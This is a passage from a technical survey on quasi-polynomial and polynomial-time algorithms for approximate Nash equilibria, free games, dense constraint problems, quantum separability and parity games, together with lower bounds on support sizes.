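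The sample must preserve the average score of each answer b to each question y when the first Merlin plays an optimal strategy a\*. There are |Y||B| of these averages. One of the guesses in step 2 agrees with a\* on S. If the sample is good, the reply to this guess loses at most 2ε compared with the best reply to a\*, so W is at most 2ε below the true value. W can't exceed the true value, because it is always the value of a real pair of strategies for the whole game. Adding ε to W therefore gives an estimate within ε of the true value when the sample is good.

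This algorithm samples from a known distribution, unlike the search for equilibria, so it has to guess only the answers. With a million questions for each Merlin, ten possible answers and ε = 0.1, the sample has 1,791 questions. The algorithm tries $10^{1791}$ sets of answers, whereas the first Merlin has $10^{1000000}$ strategies. If the answer sets have constant size, each sampled question adds only a constant number of bits to the guess, and the running time $|X|\cdot|A|^{O(\log(|Y||B|)/\varepsilon^2)}$ is polynomial for fixed ε, so a free game can be hard only if it has many possible answers.

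The method also depends on the independence of the questions. Every y can occur with every x, so a small random set S is representative for all y at once. In a general two-prover game, a given y might occur with only three of the million questions in X, and S would almost certainly miss them. Independence makes an even greater difference when the question sets are exponentially large and a short program computes V. Two Merlins who receive correlated questions can convince Arthur of any statement in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, whereas Aaronson and colleagues prove that with independent questions any polynomial number of Merlins can do no more than one.

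The square in 1/ε² comes from having to estimate averages. To tell a game of value exactly 1 from one of value at most 1 − ε, the algorithm only has to rule out every answer b that loses against a\* on more than a fraction ε of the questions in X. A sample rules out such an answer if it contains one of those questions. The probability that k draws all miss them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, so k of order log(|Y||B|)/ε is enough. In the example above, the sample shrinks from 1,791 questions to 164.

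### Dense constraints

A constraint satisfaction problem has m variables, each taking one of q values, and a list of constraints, each on k variables. The goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The problem is dense if a constant fraction of all groups of k variables have a constraint. A free game is a dense problem with k = 2. The questions are the variables, the answers are their values, and every pair of questions (x, y) has a constraint.

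Algorithms for dense problems sample variables and guess their values. The sample must approximately preserve the average score of each value of each remaining variable, and there are at most mq of these averages. For constant k, the running time is $(mq)^{O(\log(mq)/\varepsilon^2)}$. If q is also constant, there are polynomial-time approximation schemes, beginning with one by Arora, Karger and Karpinski in 1995.

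The error is $\varepsilon m^k$ constraints, which is a small fraction of the total only in dense problems. For a 3SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, ε = 0.01 allows an error of ten million clauses, so every assignment qualifies.

### Quantum states

The state of two quantum systems, A and B, is separable if it is a probabilistic mixture of states in which each system has its own independent state. Otherwise it is entangled. Brandão, Christandl and Yard (2010), in *A Quasipolynomial-Time Algorithm for the Quantum Separability Problem*, gave an algorithm that tells separable states from those at distance at least ε from every separable state. If each system has dimension d, the running time is

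$$2^{O(\log^2 d/\varepsilon^2)}=d^{\,O(\log d/\varepsilon^2)}.$$

The distance here is either the Euclidean distance or one that counts only the differences that two separate laboratories could detect if they can exchange ordinary messages. For two systems of ten qubits each, d is 1,024, so the exponent contains log² d = 100, compared with d⁴, about $10^{12}$, in earlier methods.

This algorithm uses the fact that a system can't be strongly entangled with many others at once, rather than sampling. A state of A and B has an extension to k copies if there is a joint state of A and k copies of B in which A together with any one copy has the original state. Every separable state has such an extension for all k. Brandão and colleagues prove that a state with an extension to k copies is within $O(\sqrt{\log d/k})$ of a separable one. The algorithm therefore only needs to look for an extension to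 k = O(log d/ε²) copies, which it does by semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming to matrices. The extended state is a matrix with $d^{k+1}$ rows, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. The number of copies has the same form as the number of draws in the 2003 theorem.

Brandão and Harrow (2015), in *Estimating operator norms using covering nets*, recovered these results by enumerating the points of small covers, of the kind that Maurey's sampling lemma provides for weighted averages. No such cover exists for all quantum states, because covering the unit vectors in d dimensions in Euclidean distance takes a number of points exponential in d. Sampling works only when the quantities to preserve depend on the state through probabilities.

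This obstacle appears in the *best separable state* problem, where the task is to find the highest probability with which a separable state passes a given measurement. Aaronson and colleagues conjectured that time $d^{O(\log d/\varepsilon^2)}$ is enough for every measurement. *A Simple Algorithm for Best Separable State* (2026) points out that a quasi-polynomial algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee would put QMA(2), the class of problems with proofs made of two unentangled quantum states, inside exponential time. The best known upper bound for QMA(2) is still NEXP, according to *The power of unentanglement without destructive interference* (2026).

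### Beliefs and polynomial constraints

In signaling problems, someone who knows the state of the world chooses what to reveal to others. Suppose a city knows which of n roadworks plans will go ahead, but its commuters don't. After any announcement, the commuters have a belief, a probability distribution over the n plans, and each compares the routes' average travel times under that belief. In 2015 Yu Cheng, Shaddin Dughmi and four co-authors studied the underlying problem under the name *mixture selection*. The task is to find a distribution x over the columns of a table T that maximises g(Tx), for a given function g. Here the algorithm samples columns (the plans), and each row of T has one average.

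If small changes in the averages change g only slightly, the recipe gives quasi-polynomial time. Cheng and co-authors obtained a polynomial-time scheme for the case where large errors in a small fraction of the averages also change g only slightly. A constant number of draws is then enough, because each average needs to be accurate only with high probability, so no union bound is needed. Arieli and Babichenko's theorem on games with many players uses the same argument to reduce the number of draws.

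The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities. In *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2018) allow each condition to fail by up to ε and look for solutions in the convex hull of n given points. The algorithm samples from these points so as to approximately preserve the values of the polynomials. If there are M polynomials, each with bounded coefficients, constant degree and a constant number of terms, the search takes time $n^{O(\log M/\varepsilon^5)}$.

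One application is to find an approximate equilibrium with extra properties, such as a payoff of at least 0.6 for Alice. For exact equilibria, this kind of question is NP-complete with two players and as hard as the existential theory of the reals with three. The approximate version has a quasi-polynomial scheme whenever the polynomials that express the property meet the conditions above.

### One theorem for many of these algorithms

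Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials*, prove a general theorem that yields many of these algorithms. Take M polynomials of constant degree and a polytope H, a region in n dimensions that linear inequalities define, with no negative coordinates. Under a condition on how much the polynomials vary, there is a list of

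$$n^{O(\log(Mn)/\varepsilon^2)}$$

points in H such that for every x in H, some point on the list gives all M polynomials the same values as x, to within ε.

The proof starts with the simplex, the set of all probability distributions over n items. Let Z be the empirical distribution of k random draws from a distribution x in the simplex. The expected value of f(Z) is f(x) when f is linear, but polynomials of higher degree have a small bias. If f(x) = x₁², for instance, the expected value of f(Z) is x₁² + x₁(1 − x₁)/k, which is 0.2525 instead of 0.25 when x₁ = ½ and k = 100. The bias is always of order 1/k, and replacing one draw changes f(Z) by at most a constant times 1/k. An extension of Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of a large error as in the linear case, and the union bound covers all M polynomials.

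For a single polynomial, k is of order 1/ε², so the search is a PTAS that runs in time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. De Klerk, Laurent and Parrilo had already approximated the minimum of one polynomial to within ε in time $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. They needed fewer points because at least one sample has a value no higher than the average, and the average exceeds the minimum only by the bias.

Let x be a probability distribution over the vertices of a graph, and let f(x) be the probability that two independent draws from x are adjacent. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the maximum of f is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all adjacent to one another. Finding the exact maximum is therefore NP-hard. Such a scheme approximates it to within any fixed ε in polynomial time, but that isn't precise enough to distinguish large cliques of different sizes,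 since the maximum is 0.9 when ω = 10 and about 0.909 when ω = 11.

The problem changes if x must also satisfy other linear inequalities, because the grid of k-uniform distributions may miss H entirely. For each grid point, Bernasconi and colleagues therefore solve a linear program that looks for a point of H with nearly the same values. If f is quadratic, it can be written as

$$f(x)=x^{T}Qx=\sum_i x_i\,(Qx)_i .$$

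The algorithm takes the vector u = Qx̃ at a grid point x̃, then looks for an x in H such that Qx is close to u in every coordinate and $\sum_i x_iu_i$ is close to f(x̃). This is the vector-guessing method that Alon and colleagues used for bimatrix games. For higher degrees, the algorithm repeatedly splits each polynomial in the same way until only linear ones remain.

Even a single quadratic now requires about n averages, one for each coordinate of Qx, so log n returns to the exponent. Finding the densest set of h vertices in a graph is a problem of this kind. The density is the number of edges inside the set divided by h², and the extra inequalities cap each vertex's probability at 1/h. Bernasconi and colleagues extend the known quasi-polynomial scheme for graphs to hypergraphs, whose edges join more than two vertices. As evidence that the increase from polynomial to quasi-polynomial time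 is unavoidable, they cite a lower bound for the graph problem that assumes ETH.

The theorem requires the polynomials to have a bounded range over the whole region that the sampling covers, so it doesn't apply to ordinary 3SAT. This region consists of all non-negative points whose coordinates add up to no more than those of some point in H. The value of a free game meets the condition because it is an average over all pairs of questions. In a 3SAT formula with m variables and 10m conditions, the fraction f of conditions satisfied is between 0 and 1 for genuine assignments. But the region also includes points that put a weight of m/3 on each of three variables in one condition, and there f is at least (m/3)³/(10m) = m²/270. At m = 1,000 this is about 3,700, and the exponent of the running time contains the square of the range.

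The theorem also covers games in which a player's payoff can be a nonlinear polynomial in their own probabilities. An ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist in such games, so Bernasconi and colleagues look for a local one, where no player gains more than ε to first order by changing strategy. Finding one takes time $n^{O(p^2\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ with p players. They leave open whether the 1/ε² in the exponent could be reduced to 1/ε, which Golowich studied two months later.

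The table lists what each algorithm enumerates and what must stay accurate.

| Problem | What the algorithm enumerates | What must stay accurate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimatrix game, n strategies each | Strategies sampled from each player's mix | Payoff of every row and column | $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Free game with N table entries | Answers to a sample of questions | Score of every answer to every question for the other Merlin | $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
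| Dense constraints, m variables with q values | Values of a sample of variables | Score of every value of every variable | $(mq)^{O(\log(mq)/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Mixture selection, n columns and M rows | Sampled columns | Average of every row | $n^{O(\log M/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| M polynomial constraints, n given points | Sampled points | Value of every polynomial | $n^{O(\log M/\varepsilon^5)}$ |
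| Separability in dimension d | Nothing (a semidefinite program with O(log d/ε²) copies) | – | $d^{O(\log d/\varepsilon^2)}$ |

### Problems with log² n bits to guess

Solutions to NP problems can be polynomially long. In the 1990s Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied problems whose solutions take only O(log² n) bits and can be checked in polynomial time. Trying every candidate takes time $2^{O(\log^2 n)}$, so all such problems have quasi-polynomial algorithms. Finding an approximate equilibrium is one of these problems when ε is fixed.

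Some problems of this kind involve no approximation. One is computing the VC dimension of an n×n table. A shattered set has at most log n columns, so at most 9 for a table with 1,000 rows, and naming it takes about 90 bits. Another concerns a tournament in which every player meets every other once. The problem is to find the smallest group of players such that everyone outside it lost to one of its members. Some player always beats at least half of the others, so repeatedly choosing such a player and removing them along with everyone they beat produces a group of at most 9 when there are 1,000 players. A smaller group may exist, and finding the smallest one again means guessing about 90 bits.

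Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved each of these two problems complete for a class of problems that can be solved by guessing log² n bits. If either has a polynomial-time algorithm, so does every problem in its class. NP-hardness would imply that all of NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, but this kind of completeness does not.

A padding argument connects these problems to satisfiability. Suppose a formula has m variables and we pad it with blanks to length $N=2^{\sqrt m}$. A solution then has $m=\log^2 N$ bits. If every problem with log² N bits to guess had a polynomial-time algorithm, satisfiability would take time $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$. The refutation of ETH did not give an algorithm this fast, and it is still open whether any algorithm solves satisfiability in time $2^{m^{1-\delta}}$ for some fixed δ > 0. The argument concerns the whole class, however, so an individual problem with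 short solutions may still have a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Where a faster method exists

Zero-sum games satisfy all the conditions of the recipe, and some of them need supports of order log n, but a linear program solves them in polynomial time.

The program works because each player can solve their own problem separately. Alice looks for the mix that maximises her worst-case payoff v, subject to the linear condition that she gets at least v against each of Bob's columns. Bob solves the mirror-image problem, and as Roughgarden explains, linear programming duality guarantees that their two answers form an equilibrium. Averaging two equilibria strategy by strategy therefore gives another equilibrium. This fails in the dinner game, where the average of "both Italian" and "both Thai" is the pair of coin tosses, which is not an exact equilibrium. So small supports explain why the search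 takes quasi-polynomial time, but any barrier has to come from how the two players' choices depend on each other.

Even when a problem lacks such structure, a quasi-polynomial bound can be an artefact of the method. The bound for separability stood for more than fifteen years before Malavolta (2026), in *Quantum Separability in Polynomial Time*, found a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed ε, using Euclidean distance. The main step is to maximise $(x\otimes y)^*M(x\otimes y)$ over pairs of unit vectors x and y, for a matrix M whose squared entries sum to at most 1. Here x ⊗ y is the joint state of two independent systems in states x and y.

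Malavolta first removes the parts of M that act on only one system, which contribute at most 2/√d. A random rotation of each system then spreads the rest of M almost evenly, so that, apart from a small remainder, no entry exceeds a constant times 1/d². For such a matrix, some nearly optimal x and y have no large coordinates, and rounding each coordinate to one of a constant number of values reduces the objective only slightly. The result is a dense constraint problem on d variables with four variables per constraint. Since the number of values is constant, the polynomial-time scheme for dense problems applies.

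The random rotation removes a logarithm because the algorithm no longer has to choose among polynomially many values for each sampled coordinate. The method needs the squared entries of M to have a bounded sum, but this doesn't hold for general measurements. Malavolta considers a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely in the general case, citing a hardness result of Harrow and Montanaro that assumes 3SAT is hard.

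### Parity games

Parity games also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, but it involves no sampling. In a parity game, two players, Even and Odd, move a token forever along the edges of a graph with n vertices. Each vertex has a number from 1 to d and belongs to one of the players, who chooses the next edge whenever the token is there. Even wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. The task is to decide who wins from a given vertex. In 2017 Cristian Calude and four colleagues gave an algorithm that takes time $n^{\log d+O(1)}$.

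Their algorithm keeps a short summary of the play in about log n slots. If slot i is filled, the play contains 2ⁱ moments such that the largest number between each one and the next is even. New moments fill the low slots and combine into higher ones, like carrying in a binary counter. Once the summary records more than n moments, the token must have been at the same vertex at two of them, and the largest number on the loop between them is even. If Odd can win, Odd can do so by making a fixed choice at each vertex. Every loop then has an odd maximum, so the summary never records more than n moments.

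The question is now whether Even can force the summary to fill up. This is a reachability game on pairs of a vertex and a summary, and it can be solved in time polynomial in the number of pairs. Each slot in the summary is either empty or holds one of the d numbers. For n = 1,000, eleven slots are enough, so with d = 20 there are at most 21¹¹ summaries, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴.

The algorithm gives an exact answer and uses neither ε nor a probability distribution. One logarithm in the exponent comes from the number of slots, and the other from the number of bits needed to fill each slot.

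## What polynomial-time methods can and cannot reach

If ε is large enough, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game takes polynomial time. At ε = 1 any pair of strategies works, because no payoff exceeds 1. Since 2006, a series of polynomial-time algorithms has lowered the error guaranteed for every game from ¾ to about 0.31. The hardness results cover only errors below some very small constant that nobody has worked out, so the range between that constant and 0.31 is open.

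Researchers have also proved that several natural methods can't reach an arbitrarily small error in polynomial time. These proofs don't assume that any problem is hard, but each covers only one kind of algorithm.

### An error of one half

Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis gave a polynomial-time algorithm for an error of ¾ in 2006. In the same year Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached ½ with a much simpler method:

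1. Pick any row i for Alice.
2. Let j be Bob's best response to i.
3. Let k be Alice's best response to j.
4. Alice plays i and k with probability ½ each, and Bob plays j.

Suppose Alice starts with rock in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win pays 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Bob's best response is paper, and Alice's best response to paper is scissors. So Alice mixes rock and scissors equally while Bob plays paper. Alice's expected payoff is ½, and she would get 1 by always playing scissors, a gain of ½. Bob's expected payoff is also ½. He would get ¾ from rock, which draws against rock and beats scissors, so his gain is ¼. Neither player can gain more than ½ by switching, so these strategies form a ½-Nash equilibrium.

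The same reasoning works in every game. Alice plays a best response half of the time, so she can gain only in the other half, and by at most 1. Bob's column is a best response to i, so he can gain only in the half of the time when Alice plays k. The algorithm reads one row of Bob's table and one column of Alice's, which is 2n of the 2n² payoffs.

### Linear programs below one half

*Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, 2007) lowered the error to about 0.382. Suppose we knew the payoffs u and v that Alice and Bob receive at some exact equilibrium. A linear program could then find strategies x and y such that no row pays Alice more than u against y and no column pays Bob more than v against x. Since payoffs are never negative, neither player could gain more than the larger of u and v by switching strategies.

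This works well when the equilibrium payoffs are low. When they are high, short lists of strategies help. A sample that has to preserve only a few payoffs need not grow with n, so there are lists α for Alice and β for Bob, each of 4/δ² strategies, whose payoffs against each other are within δ of u and v.

The algorithm tries all payoffs u and v on a fine grid and all pairs of lists. For each guess, it adds conditions to the linear program so that Alice earns about u when she plays α against y or x against β, and Bob likewise earns about v. Each player then uses the list with probability w and the linear program's strategy otherwise. Ignoring terms of order δ, Alice earns at least u unless both players use the linear program's strategies, so her payoff is at least $u(1-(1-w)^2)$. A deviation earns her at most 1 against β and at most u against y. Her gain is therefore at most

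$$w+(1-w)u-u\left(1-(1-w)^2\right)=w+u\,(1-3w+w^2).$$

At $w=(3-\sqrt5)/2\approx0.382$ the bracket is zero, so the gain is at most 0.382 for any u. The same holds for Bob. The paper instead lets w grow with the larger of the two equilibrium payoffs, and the bound it prints fails for the player with the smaller payoff once w exceeds 0.382. Fixing w at $(3-\sqrt5)/2$ avoids this failure.

The algorithm achieves an error of 0.382 + δ in time $n^{O(1/\delta^2)}$. At δ = 0.01 each list has 40,000 strategies, so the algorithm is polynomial but impractical.

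Bosse, Byrka and Markakis, in *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, reached the same 0.382 with a single linear program. They start from an equilibrium (x\*, y\*) of the zero-sum game in which Alice receives A − B, the difference between the two payoffs. Suppose that in the original game Alice could gain g by switching strategies at this pair, and Bob could gain at most g. If Alice switches to her best response r, her payoff rises by g. Because no switch of hers can raise A − B, Bob's payoff must also rise by at least g. His payoff is then at least g, so he can gain at most 1 − g by switching.

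Bob then moves probability q from y\* to his best response to r. After this, he can gain at most (1 − q)(1 − g) by deviating. Alice's strategy r is a best response to y\*, so she can gain only when Bob plays something else, and her gain is at most q. The two bounds are equal at q = (1 − g)/(2 − g). The algorithm keeps (x\*, y\*) if g is at most 0.382 and makes both switches otherwise.

This method gives its weakest guarantee when g is between ⅓ and ½. If Alice mixes r with x\* for most of that range, the guarantee improves to ½ − 1/(3√6), about 0.364. Bosse and colleagues give a game with three strategies per player on which their algorithm does no better than this.

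### Descent on the larger regret

A player's regret is the most that the player could gain by switching strategies. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player's regret exceeds ε, so an algorithm can look for one by reducing the larger regret step by step. This is easy if Bob's strategy is fixed, because the larger regret is then a convex function of Alice's strategy. It isn't convex in both strategies together, so a downhill search can get stuck at a pair that is far from an equilibrium.

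Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis showed in 2007 that the point where the search gets stuck is still useful. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* sets out their algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the strategy of the player with the larger regret until the two regrets are equal.
2. Solve a linear program for the pair of strategies towards which the larger regret falls fastest.
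3. Move a small fraction of the way there, or stop if the regret falls at a rate of at most δ in every direction.

Let (x, y) be the pair at which the search stops. The dual of the last linear program also supplies a best response w for Alice against y, a best response z for Bob against x, and a weight P between 0 and 1. Let λ be how much more Alice earns from w than from x when Bob plays z. Let μ be how much more Bob earns from z than from y when Alice plays w. Since moving towards (x, z) or towards (w, y) doesn't help, the regret at (x, y) is at most Pλ + δ and also at most (1 − P)μ + δ. Whatever P is, one of these bounds is at most

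$$\frac{\lambda\mu}{\lambda+\mu}+\delta .$$

The pair (x, y) is therefore good if λ or μ is small. If both are large, (w, z) is good, because Alice earns at least λ there and Bob at least μ, so neither can gain more than 1 − min(λ, μ) by deviating. The better of the two pairs is already a (0.382 + δ)-approximate equilibrium. The worst case is λ = 1 and μ ≈ 0.618, where both bounds equal 0.382.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393 + δ by adding a pair in which either Alice mixes w and x while Bob plays z, or Bob mixes his two strategies while Alice plays w. Nobody improved on this for fifteen years. The difficult games have the smaller of λ and μ between ½ and ⅔ and the larger above ⅔. In 2022 Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis handled these games by also using a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's two strategies, which gives ⅓ + δ. Each algorithm does no better than its guarantee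 on some games, so a sharper analysis couldn't have lowered either error.

In October 2026 Dongchen Li and Hanyu Li reached about 0.30954 + δ in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Their algorithm keeps the descent and adds two operations. The first fixes one player's strategy and uses a linear program to find the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two players' regrets. The dual of this program again supplies a new strategy for the player whose strategy was fixed. The algorithm applies this operation to w and z, then to the two resulting dual strategies. The second operation lets Alice mix x with w and Bob mix y with z, and finds the best two mixing probabilities. The two operations give five candidate pairs, and the algorithm returns the one with the smallest regret.

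The proof supposes that all five candidates have regret above some threshold. The guarantees of the steps then become inequalities in a fixed number of payoffs and weights, however many strategies the game has. If the threshold exceeds 0.30954, the inequalities contradict one another. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Li and Li started the work after corresponding with Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reports a guarantee of ⅓ − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

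### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, such as rock-paper-scissors, the two players face the same payoffs with their roles exchanged, so Bob's table is the transpose of Alice's table A. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixed strategy p. In 2011, Kontogiannis and Spirakis gave a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves error ⅓ + δ in symmetric games. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) lowered the error to 1 − 1/√2 + δ, about 0.293 + δ.

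Their algorithm first finds the x that minimises

$$\max_i (Ax)_i-\min_j (x^{T}A)_j .$$

This is the difference between the most anyone can earn against x and the least x can earn against anyone. It is at least as large as the regret when both players use x, and a linear program finds the x that minimises it. Let v be the minimum. The dual solution contains another strategy, a, that earns at least v against every opponent and at least 2v against itself. If both players use a, their regret is at most 1 − 2v. At least one of v and 1 − 2v is at most ⅓, which recovers the older bound.

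The algorithm repairs a when v is larger than the target ε. It solves a zero-sum game in which both players are limited to strategies that are best or nearly best against a. If some mixture guarantees at least 1 − ε in this game, it earns that much against itself and is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Otherwise there is a mixture z against which none of those strategies earns more than 1 − ε. The algorithm then shifts some probability from a to z. This reduces what a deviator can earn, and the players' own payoff doesn't fall too far because a earns at least v against every strategy. One repair gives an error of √7/2 − 1, about 0.323. Thirteen give exactly 0.3, and the error approaches 1 − 1/√2 as the number of repairs grows.

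### Well-supported equilibria

The half-and-half construction can have the largest possible error under the stricter notion of a well-supported equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, Alice plays rock half of the time and earns 0 from it, although scissors would earn 1. Kontogiannis and Spirakis found a polynomial-time algorithm for well-supported ⅔-Nash equilibria in 2010, and later work lowered the error only to 0.6608 and then 0.6528.

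For errors just above ½ there was also a faster search, whose exponent contained log log n where the 2003 search has log n. Deligkas and colleagues took this as a sign that polynomial time might be possible, and in 2022 they found an algorithm for well-supported (½ + δ)-Nash equilibria. It begins with two zero-sum games. In one, Bob tries only to keep Alice's payoff low, and in the other Alice tries only to keep Bob's low. Three cases follow:

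- Each player can hold the other to at most ½. If both do so, every strategy is within ½ of the best response.
- Suppose instead that Bob can't hold Alice to ½ and the value of her game is at least that of his. All the strategies in her optimal mix earn the value of the game when Bob plays his optimal y\*, and no row earns more. A linear program looks for a mix of these strategies that holds Bob to ½. If it finds one, that mix and y\* form a well-supported ½-Nash equilibrium.
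- If it finds none, there must be a pair of mixed strategies in which every strategy that either player uses earns at least ½. The algorithm searches for such a pair among short lists.

The lists can be short because no deviation can earn more than 1, so each strategy on a player's list only needs to earn at least ½ − δ. The union bound therefore covers only the lists, not all n strategies. With k draws per player, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of failure by $2ke^{-2k\delta^2}$, which is below 1 at k = 2 ln(1/δ)/δ². At δ = 0.1 this is 461 draws, regardless of the size of the game.

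The table gives the best guarantees at each stage. The error is the number shown plus an arbitrarily small δ, except in the ½ and 0.364 rows for ordinary equilibria.

| Notion and class of games | Error | Year | How the algorithm finds the strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-Nash, all games | ½ | 2006 | Two best responses |
| ε-Nash, all games | 0.382 | 2007 | Guessed payoffs and lists, then a linear program |
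| ε-Nash, all games | 0.364 | 2007 | One zero-sum game, then a switch by each player |
| ε-Nash, all games | 0.3393 | 2007 | Descent, then mixing |
| ε-Nash, all games | ⅓ | 2022 | Descent, then mixing with an extra best response |
| ε-Nash, all games | 0.3095 | 2026 | Descent, four linear programs and an optimised mixture |
| ε-Nash, symmetric games | 0.293 | 2026 | A sequence of zero-sum games |
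| Well-supported, all games | ½ | 2022 | Two zero-sum games, then a linear program or a short search |

### Why small supports stop at one half

The construction for ½ uses at most two strategies per player. Every algorithm in the table with a smaller error uses linear programs, whose solutions can have supports of any size. Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi proved that for every ε below ½, some games have no ε-Nash equilibrium with supports smaller than about log n. Althöfer's zero-sum games had already shown this for errors below ¼.

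A random game proves it. For each cell of an n×n table, toss a coin to decide which player receives 1, and give the other 0. Fix any k of Bob's columns. A given row wins against all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, so the probability that no row does is at most $e^{-n/2^k}$. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose the columns, and the same count applies to sets of Alice's rows. The probability that some set of k strategies has no reply that beats all of them is therefore at most

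$$2n^k e^{-n/2^k}.$$

For large n, this is below 1 when k is at most log n − 2 log log n. For n = 1,000,000, it is below 1 for every k up to 12.

Suppose both players use at most k strategies in a game where every such set has a winning reply. Alice has a row that beats everything Bob plays, and Bob has a column that beats everything Alice plays, so each could earn 1 by switching. But their current payoffs add up to 1, so one of them earns at most ½ and would gain at least ½ by switching.

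A search for approximate equilibria with small supports can reach an error of ½ using only two strategies per player. Any smaller error can require about log n strategies per player, and trying all supports of that size takes quasi-polynomial time. Sampling shows that O(log n/ε²) strategies are always enough, so for fixed ε below ½ the log n bound is tight up to a constant factor.

This limit applies only to searches over small supports. The random game is zero-sum apart from a shift in the payoffs, so a linear program finds an exact equilibrium with a large support. For errors between 0.31 and ½, polynomial-time algorithms exist that work on all games, although no search over constant-size supports does.

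The same gap appears with more players. According to *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players* (2008), strategies with constant support can achieve an error of 1 − 1/p in games with p players, but no smaller. For three players this limit is ⅔, while Li and Li describe a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves ½ + δ.

### Supports of well-supported equilibria

Well-supported equilibria need large supports at even larger errors. Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues (2013), in *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3*, construct games in which every well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below ⅔ has supports of order at least $(\log n)^{1/3}$.

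The games come from a random tournament, in which a coin toss decides the match between each pair of contestants. Alice picks one contestant and Bob picks a set of k. Bob receives 1 if Alice's contestant is in his set, and Alice receives 1 if her contestant beats everyone in it. If Alice uses only k contestants, Bob can guarantee himself a payoff of 1 by picking exactly those. If Bob uses only k sets, they have at most k² members in total, so with enough contestants there is one who beats them all, and Alice can guarantee herself 1 by picking that contestant.

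If both players use at most k strategies, each could therefore earn 1 by switching. So when ε is below ⅔, every strategy in use must earn more than ⅓. The wins form a directed graph, with an arrow from a strategy of one player to a strategy of the other whenever the second wins against the first. Anbalagan and colleagues prove that if every strategy in use earns more than ⅓, this graph contains a cycle of length four. But such a cycle would require two contestants who each beat the other, which is impossible in a tournament.

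In a well-supported equilibrium with error below 1, every strategy in use must win against something the opponent plays. If each player uses at most two strategies, the arrows therefore contain a cycle among at most four strategies. The game has no cycle that short, so supports of size two can't guarantee any constant error below 1 for well-supported equilibria. They do guarantee ½ for ordinary approximate equilibria.

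Daskalakis and colleagues had hoped in 2006 that somewhat larger constant supports would work. They reduced the problem to a conjecture that there are constants k and l such that every directed graph has either a cycle of length at most k or a set of at most l vertices that no single vertex dominates. If the conjecture had held with k = l = 3, every game would have had a well-supported ⅚-Nash equilibrium with at most three strategies per player. *Large Supports are required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (2015) disproved the conjecture using a 1973 theorem of John Haight in additive number theory. For every ε below 1 and every constant, there are games whose well-supported ε-Nash equilibria all have supports larger than that constant.

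The polynomial-time algorithm for ½ + δ is consistent with this, because in its first two cases it returns solutions of linear programs, whose supports may be large. It uses short lists only in games where both players can earn at least ½ from everything they play.

### Algorithms that only test candidates

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call an algorithm *oblivious* if, like the 2003 search, it uses the payoff tables only to test its candidates. Formally, it draws pairs of mixed strategies from a probability distribution that depends only on n and ε, until one passes the test. Algorithms that go through a fixed list also count, since they can draw from the list at random instead.

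Oblivious algorithms can be fast on special classes. The scheme that Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found for games with a thinly spread equilibrium just draws short lists of strategies uniformly at random, and for fixed ε a polynomial number of attempts is enough. For general games, however, they proved that some game requires at least on the order of

$$n^{(0.8-34\varepsilon)\log n}$$

draws on average. Here ε refers to well-supported equilibria with payoffs between −1 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1 the 34 becomes 68, so the bound says something only for ε below about 0.012.

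The proof builds many games, no two of which share an approximate equilibrium. Each game is defined by a set S of ℓ rows, where ℓ is even, and Bob's columns are the subsets of S with ℓ/2 members. Alice receives −1 if her row is outside S, 1 if it is in Bob's subset and 0 otherwise. Bob receives 0 if Alice's row is in his subset and 1 otherwise. Since the game has as many rows as columns, n is the number of these subsets, so ℓ is about log n.

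For example, let ℓ = 4, so that n = 6, and let S be rows 1 to 4. If Alice plays these with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, Bob picks a pair without row 1 and wins with probability 0.6. Alice can hold him to ½ only by playing all four rows equally. In general, her strategy in any ε-equilibrium is within 8ε of the uniform one on S, summing the absolute differences in probability over all rows. There are $n^{\log n}$ possible sets S, up to lower-order terms in the exponent, and by a counting argument we can choose $n^{(0.8-34\varepsilon)\log n}$ of them so that no two of their games share an ε-equilibrium. Each draw can succeed for at most one of these games, so some game needs at least that many draws on average.

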